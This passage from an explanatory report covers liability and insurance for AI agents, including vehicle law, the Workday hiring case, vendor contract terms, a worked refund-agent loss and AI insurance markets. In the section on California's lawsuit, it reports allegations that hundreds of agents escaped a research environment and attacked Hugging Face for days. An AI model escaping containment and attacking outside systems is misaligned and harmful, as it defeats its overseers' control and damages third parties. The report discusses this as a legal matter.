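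39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must state where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself. The Act aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. These rules wouldn't have protected McGee, because Autopilot required him to keep watching the road.

The Act changes who can be prosecuted, while a 2018 law covers compensation. The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that insurers pay other road users for crashes that automated vehicles cause. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore get paid without having to investigate the software.

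Most of this is not yet in force. Permits for automated passenger services, such as taxis, became available on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports that restrictions on marketing terms will follow on 7 January 2027. In *Accelerating automated vehicles*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects a wider rollout in the second half of 2027, when the main rules should take effect.

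A retailer and its vendor could copy part of this approach in their contract. For example, the vendor could answer for mistakes on refunds of up to €200 for listed products in the EU, and the retailer for mistakes in any other use. This would be harder to apply than the British rules because no regulator tests refund agents, and because a car's records show more clearly whether it was driving itself.

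### Suing vendors and developers in the US

In most of the cases so far, a product or the organisation using it has harmed someone. *Mobley v. Workday* raises the possibility that a software vendor is liable because it helps make its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

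Workday argued that it only supplied software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants. Under this theory, a spreadsheet maker wouldn't be liable merely because an employer used its product to filter applicants. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminated, and no court has yet found that it did.

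If the theory succeeds, a vendor will have good reason to do its own testing for discrimination. It may also be tempted to leave more of the decision to its customers, at least on paper. Courts would then have to examine who really made the decision, as the EU Court of Justice did with SCHUFA's credit scores.

California's suit against OpenAI concerns a developer's conduct before any sale. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. It says OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models and missed earlier signs that agents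 had escaped. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which would counter a claim that OpenAI could not have foreseen it, the main defence still available under California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy.

The state relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that it also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. The state is asking for civil penalties and court orders, so even a complete victory might not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so the case won't necessarily show when a developer is liable for an agent that a customer runs.

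A draft federal law, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. This rule could help an outsider such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI. It might do little for a retailer that loses money through an agent it bought, because the retailer may not count as a third party. Congress would also have to decide what "unintended" means when a deployer's vague instructions contributed to the harm.

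### What the contract with the vendor can do

These laws rarely cover a company's own financial loss, so the retailer depends on what its vendor has promised. Four kinds of contract term matter most.

A warranty is a promise about the product, for instance that the agent will decide at least 98% of an agreed set of test cases correctly after every update. If the vendor breaks this promise, the retailer can claim damages. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse particular losses, such as claims from customers whose data the agent leaks. A liability cap limits the total the vendor must pay, often to one year's fees. Many contracts also exclude "indirect" losses, so the retailer should state in the contract that refunds paid by mistake count as direct.

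The contract should also require the vendor to log the model version, instructions, evidence and actions behind each decision, and to keep those logs long enough for later claims. Without them, the retailer may be unable to prove that the vendor's update caused a loss. Under the new product rules, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so a vendor that deletes logs after six months could do so long before a claim arrives.

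A liability cap binds only the companies that agree to it. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer can't use a cap to limit what it owes a person injured by a defective product. In many legal systems, courts also won't enforce a cap after deliberate wrongdoing, and in some they won't enforce one after gross negligence.

### A €500,000 loss

Suppose the retailer pays a vendor €60,000 a year for the refund agent, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount. In November, an update makes the agent accept almost any photograph as proof of damage. Fraudsters notice and start making about 130 false claims a day, averaging €60 each. These cost €7,800 a day on top of the usual €17,000 in refunds, so the total stays just below the €25,000 daily cap. The retailer has stopped checking its weekly sample of 50 decisions to save time during the Christmas season, and it doesn't discover the problem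 for 64 days. By then it has lost about €500,000.

If the vendor admits that the update broke its warranty, it pays €60,000. The retailer bears the other €440,000 before any insurance. The table shows how the result would change under other terms.

| Arrangement | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees, no insurance | €60,000 | €0 | €440,000 |
| Same cap, with insurance that pays up to €250,000 after the first €50,000 | €60,000 | €250,000 | €190,000 |
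| Same cap and insurance, but the policy excludes AI | €60,000 | €0 | €440,000 |
| Cap of five years' fees, no insurance | €300,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| The retailer can't prove that the update was at fault, no insurance | €0 | €0 | €500,000 |

The vendor might argue that the retailer shares the blame because it stopped its checks, but the cap is so low that this would hardly matter. If the court held the retailer half responsible and reduced its claim to €250,000 before applying the cap, the vendor would still pay €60,000. The vendor would pay less only if the retailer's share of the blame exceeded 88%.

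A low cap can also discourage the vendor from testing. Suppose a €20,000 test would reduce the yearly chance of this fault from 10% to 2%. The test would save the retailer and vendor a combined average of €40,000 a year (8% of €500,000), but the vendor would save only €4,800 of that (8% of €60,000). If the retailer were its only client, the vendor would skip the test, even though the combined saving would be twice the cost.

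However, if the vendor had 100 similar clients using the same update, its expected saving would be €480,000, clearly more than the cost of the test. Caps are therefore more of a problem for faults that affect one client, such as a mistake in the retailer's own settings. The retailer should try to negotiate a higher cap for those.

Removing the cap might not help much. If each of the 100 clients lost €500,000, the vendor would owe €50 million and could go bankrupt. The vendor might have a claim against the model's developer, but their contract probably has a cap too. The retailer should therefore ask what insurance the vendor carries as well as what it promises to pay.

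### What insurers exclude and cover

The retailer's existing policies may not cover the remaining €440,000. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or causes certain other harms, such as defamation. It doesn't usually cover money that the business gives away by mistake. Crime insurance may cover fraud but exclude money that the business parts with voluntarily, and the retailer and its insurer could disagree about whether an agent's payment was voluntary. Cyber insurance often requires a security breach, and there was none here.

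Some insurers are also excluding AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One form, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, excludes only harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for management and professional liability policies. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, which could include a claim in which AI played only a small part.

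Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays if a system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, for instance if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy could suit the Christmas case, because the update made the agent worse. It would be less useful for an agent that performed as expected and still made an expensive mistake.

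Insurers need evidence about an agent before they can offer this kind of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, combines insurance with a standard, AIUC-1, under which outside testers check an agent's security and reliability. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced insurance for agents on its platform after obtaining AIUC-1 certification. The retailer's authorisation record and promotion gates would give an insurer much of this evidence, such as the agent's spending limits, its error rate in tests and who can switch it off.

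A business must answer an insurer's questions truthfully when it applies for cover, and then follow the policy's conditions. If the retailer had promised to check 50 decisions a week but had stopped doing so, the insurer might refuse to pay for the Christmas loss. The outcome in the second row of the table would then be the same as in the first.

### Will premiums reward good design?

Supporters of AI insurance hope that it will encourage safer systems by charging careful companies less. If a retailer has a 1% chance of losing €500,000 in a year with strict controls and a 4% chance with weak ones, its expected annual losses are €5,000 and €20,000 respectively. An insurer that could tell strict controls from weak ones could therefore offer a discount of about €15,000 a year for the strict ones. Insurance has encouraged safer practices before. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many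 cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the user's phone as well as a password.

Insurers currently have too few AI claims to set such discounts accurately. If they insured 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones for a year, they would expect one claim from the careful group and four from the careless group. But there is a 26% chance that the careful group would make two or more claims, and a 9% chance that the careless group would make one or none. Insurers could get a clearer answer by waiting several years, but by then the companies would be using different models.

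Insurers can inspect an AI system's controls instead of waiting for claims. They don't need years of data to see that a spending limit enforced outside the model is safer than one written in its instructions. It is much harder to tell how much safer it is, or whether a certificate predicts fewer losses. Until insurers know, they may base premiums on features that are easy to check but make little difference.

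Shared models create a more serious problem, because one fault can hit many clients at once, just as it could hit all thirty of the retailer's agents. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing €500,000. It would pay about €5 million a year if the losses were independent, but a faulty update to a model they all use could cost it €500 million, so it needs far more capital.

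A software update has already caused losses on this scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, only 10–20% of which was insured. Insurers can protect themselves by limiting how many clients they cover who use the same model, or by excluding widespread failures, though such an exclusion would leave companies uninsured against one of the losses they are least able to predict.

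Insurers also have an interest in keeping liability narrow. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members have nearly 63% of the US property and casualty market, joined the brief supporting Tesla. It may reasonably prefer predictable damages, which are easier to insure. But an insurer that benefits when courts demand fewer safety features can't be relied on to demand those features in the courts' place.

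For now, the retailer should treat insurance as a way to survive a large loss, not as proof that its agent is safe. Its own checks may also be far cheaper than insurance. In the Christmas case, the retailer saved about €560 in staff time by skipping nine weeks of samples. Nearly a third of the agent's decisions were wrong, so the first weekly sample would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The loss would then have been about €55,000, less than the vendor's cap.
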